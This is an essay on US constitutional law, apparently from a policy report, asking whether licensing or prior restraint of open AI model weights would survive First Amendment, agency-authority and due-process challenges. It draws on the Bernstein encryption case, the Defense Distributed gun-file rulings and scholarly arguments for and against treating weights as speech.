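A prior restraint stops people from saying something, instead of punishing them afterwards. US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because the public never gets to judge what the government suppressed. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

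Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. In a "classic" prior restraint, the government suppresses particular speech and must show that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In an "administrative" one, people must apply for permission before they speak, which courts can accept if the procedure protects applicants well enough. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a licence to publish weights as administrative and to uphold it, even if the First Amendment covers weights.

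Judges also have to decide how closely to examine the government's reasons.

| Level of review | What the government must show | When a court might apply it to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Weights are speech in their own right, or the rule targets the ideas a model conveys |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and restricts speech no more than it needs to | Weights are partly expressive, and the rule targets what they can do |
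| Ordinary review | The rule has a reasonable basis | Weights are not speech, and the rule does not burden anyone else's speech |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny. They often survive intermediate scrutiny, and nearly always survive ordinary review.

### The Bernstein encryption case

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with the source code, the version of a program that people write and read. US export rules listed encryption software with weapons, so he needed the State Department's permission. The department refused permission for both the paper and the code, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024).

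Bernstein sued and won. The district court held that the paper and the source code were both speech, comparing the code to mathematical or musical notation. It even thought the First Amendment covered object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but on narrower grounds. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that the code was still protected even though a computer could run it. The judges did not decide whether object code was protected. They also objected to the licensing system, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants too few safeguards.

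That opinion is no longer binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The dispute ended before that panel could rule. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled and let Bernstein post his paper and code.

Other courts have used the reasoning anyway. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that source code can be speech but upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could therefore accept that weights are speech and still uphold a licence requirement.

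### The argument that weights are not speech

Rozenshtein thinks weights are closer to object code than to Snuffle's source code. Anyone who knows a little Python can read the source code for a small model and see what it does. The model's weights are a list of numbers, and even an expert can't understand them without running the model or analysing them with other software. People publish weights mainly so that computers can use them.

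Rozenshtein doesn't think weights count as speech just because a researcher can learn a lot from them. He borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's point that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the lock. If that made the padlock speech, almost every object and action would be speech too.

*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article by Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, adds that no human writes the weights. Developers build general models to produce almost any statement, including ones the developers don't know or would reject, so it is hard to treat the output as the developer's message. The article defended California's SB 1047 on these grounds. The bill restricted models because of what they could help people do, which the article compares to banning outdoor fires during a drought. Such a ban is lawful even though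 it stops protesters from burning effigies.

Even on this view, the government's power would have limits. Salib and his co-authors agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. They also think a safety rule could fail in court if officials rejected every application unread or deliberately set a standard nobody could meet. In a separate law review article, Salib argues that the First Amendment protects tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers, but less than it protects speech itself.

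Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all. But he argued in 2024 that most users didn't need the weights because they used closed models or cloud services. That argument is weaker now that many startups depend on open models. Even startups that use a cloud service need a host that has the weights.

### The argument for strict scrutiny

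Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, distinguishes a language model's weights from the software that runs them. The software is a set of instructions, which courts generally protect less. The weights are data representing a large body of human speech that the developer selected. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

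Courts protect editors who select and arrange other people's words. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that this protection extends to social media companies' decisions about what to show users, even when algorithms apply those decisions. Paradis sees no good reason to treat a developer's choice of training data differently.

Paradis answers the objection that weights are unreadable numbers by pointing out that a digital photograph is also unreadable until software decodes it. Speech also doesn't need a clear message to be protected, since the First Amendment covers music. He concedes that a photograph's file reproduces one image while a model can produce endless contradictory statements, but he finds nothing in existing law that makes this difference decisive.

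In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) also invokes the public's right to receive information, whatever its source. This right could matter a great deal for Chinese models. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, probably has no First Amendment rights of its own, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have none. But Americans who wanted to download the model could argue that a ban violated their right to receive it.

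The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, thinks restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns as the old encryption controls. It accepts that serious cybersecurity risks might eventually justify limited rules.

Paradis's argument is more convincing for the choices that shape a model's opinions and style than for an ability such as breaking into a water utility, which expresses no view and which the developer may not have intended. *NetChoice* doesn't settle the matter. In a separate opinion in that case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves the judgement to an AI tool. *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, an early commentary on the decision, doubted that the First Amendment would stop even onerous AI regulation.

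Even if Paradis is right, the government could win. He notes that laws protecting national security have sometimes survived strict scrutiny. Preventing a pandemic is clearly a compelling interest, so the dispute would probably be over whether the rule was narrow enough. The developer could argue that a rival's open model already gave the same help, and a judge might reasonably ask what a ban would achieve. In a similar case in 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

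### The 2026 ruling on gun files

The closest recent decision concerns files for 3D-printing guns. New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who are not registered or licensed gun manufacturers, and Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes the files, sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the Third Circuit ruled for the state on February 12. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the judges accepted that code could be protected speech but found the company hadn't given enough facts to show its own code was expressive.

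In August, the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the ruling conflicts with *Junger*. By their account, the Sixth Circuit first treats code that communicates something as speech, and considers what the code does only when deciding whether the government may restrict it. The Third Circuit considers the code's function at the start, so a functional file may get no First Amendment protection.

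A developer of open weights would much prefer the Sixth Circuit's approach. Blackman and Flores stress that the gun files "do not self-execute", and the same is true of weights, which need other software to run. That probably wouldn't be enough in the Third Circuit, where the developer would have to show what its weights express, perhaps with evidence of how it chose the training data. Even a Supreme Court ruling on gun files might leave weights undecided, because a person can open a design file and see the part it describes, which isn't possible with weights.

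An earlier case involving Defense Distributed concerned a requirement more like a licence. The State Department had required the company to get approval before posting gun files online, on the theory that posting them publicly was an export. According to Midpage's *Defense Distributed v. United States*, the court refused to suspend that requirement during the lawsuit. The judge thought the theory was at least plausible and that the public interest favoured the government. The two sides later settled, so this case didn't produce a final answer either.

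### Agency authority and due process

A licence could fail in court even if weights are not speech, because a federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency regulates a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that licensing AI models would need a new law. Thorlin (2026) also thinks, in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, that the Supreme Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

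Existing export law fits weights better than it fits access to a chatbot. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights "the actual technology item itself", whereas Fable users never received them. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that export rules exempt widely disseminated software, and the Biden-era rule on weights is no longer in force. The courts never decided whether the Fable order was lawful, because Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over it, dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

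The Constitution also requires due process, meaning the government must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Mark and Scher don't expect this to be a serious obstacle, but they want the law to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Suppose a company spends $300 million training a model and the agency then refuses a licence. If the law promises a licence to everyone who meets its criteria, a company that thinks it qualifies can demand notice and a hearing. Its claim is weaker if the agency can refuse for any reason.

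Lawmakers might therefore give the agency wide discretion to avoid hearings. That would make the law more vulnerable under the First Amendment, since one of the Ninth Circuit's objections in Bernstein's case was that officials had unlimited discretion. Clear criteria would be safer, even though they would give applicants more rights.

Mark and Scher think slow rulemaking is the bigger problem for a licensing agency, because AI could change a great deal before a new rule took effect. Congress could help by putting the main criteria in the law and letting the agency update only the technical tests.

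### Speech protections in a licensing system

Vagle proposes that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court's decisions on permits and film censorship indicate what those protections should be:

- **Narrow criteria.** The law should say which dangerous abilities justify a refusal and what evidence the agency needs. Officials should have no room to consider a model's political opinions or its developer's.
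- **A short deadline.** The agency should have to decide within a brief, fixed period, so that it can't block a release by doing nothing.
- **The burden on the government.** In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court held that a film censor had to go to court and prove that a film was unprotected. The equivalent here would be for the agency to prove that the model was dangerous.
- **Prompt court review.** A judge should reach a final decision quickly. *Freedman* allows a short restraint in the meantime, so the weights could stay private until the judge ruled.

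In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court said that a permit rule unrelated to the content of speech doesn't need every *Freedman* safeguard, though it still needs standards clear enough for a court to review. A licence based only on a model's dangerous abilities might qualify as such a rule. But if Congress left out safeguards that a court considered necessary, the court could strike down the whole licensing system.

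A licensing agency could also misuse its power to punish a company, which is a good reason for protections even if weights aren't speech. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the government labelled it a "supply chain risk". In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures. Jones Walker's *The Orwell Card* quotes her objection to branding an American company a potential saboteur "for expressing disagreement with the government". *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies still has few clear limits. The limits Anthropic proposed on an agency's powers are meant to prevent such abuse.

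The deadline would be the hardest protection to reconcile with safety, because worst-case testing takes time. Khan's idea of a time-limited extension could help, especially if the agency had to ask a judge for it and explain which tests remained.

### A duty to report compared with a ban without permission

Suppose Congress is choosing between two rules for the most capable models. One requires a developer to test its model and publish the results before releasing the weights. The other requires an agency's approval before release.

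The testing requirement mostly regulates conduct, but making a company publish the results compels it to speak. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain that courts are most lenient when a compelled disclosure is commercial, factual and uncontroversial. A statement that a fine-tuned model completed three of ten simulated attacks has a good chance of qualifying. Requiring a company to state that its model poses an unacceptable risk to society is more vulnerable to challenge, because it forces the company to give an opinion. Partly for this reason, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online businesses report on risks to children.

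Elon Musk's xAI is challenging a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, but applied a stricter test than courts have usually used for disclosures and said xAI might still win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A reporting duty is therefore not completely safe from being struck down, though even a badly drafted one would leave developers free to publish their weights.

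The permission rule is more vulnerable to legal challenge because it prevents publication altogether. If weights are not speech, the rule would probably survive as long as Congress had clearly authorised it. If they are partly expressive, it could survive intermediate scrutiny with criteria based on dangerous abilities and the safeguards described above. If they are fully protected speech, the government would have to justify both the restriction and the requirement to ask first. A licence limited to models shown to be able to help cause mass deaths might be upheld. A licence for every model above a compute threshold would be much harder to defend, because it would delay many harmless models to find a few dangerous ones.

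A 30-day notice requirement would carry less legal risk than a licence, especially if the government had to prove to a judge that a particular model was dangerous before it could block the release for longer. A developer could still challenge the requirement as a prior restraint because it would delay publication, but the delay would end on a fixed date unless a judge blocked the release.
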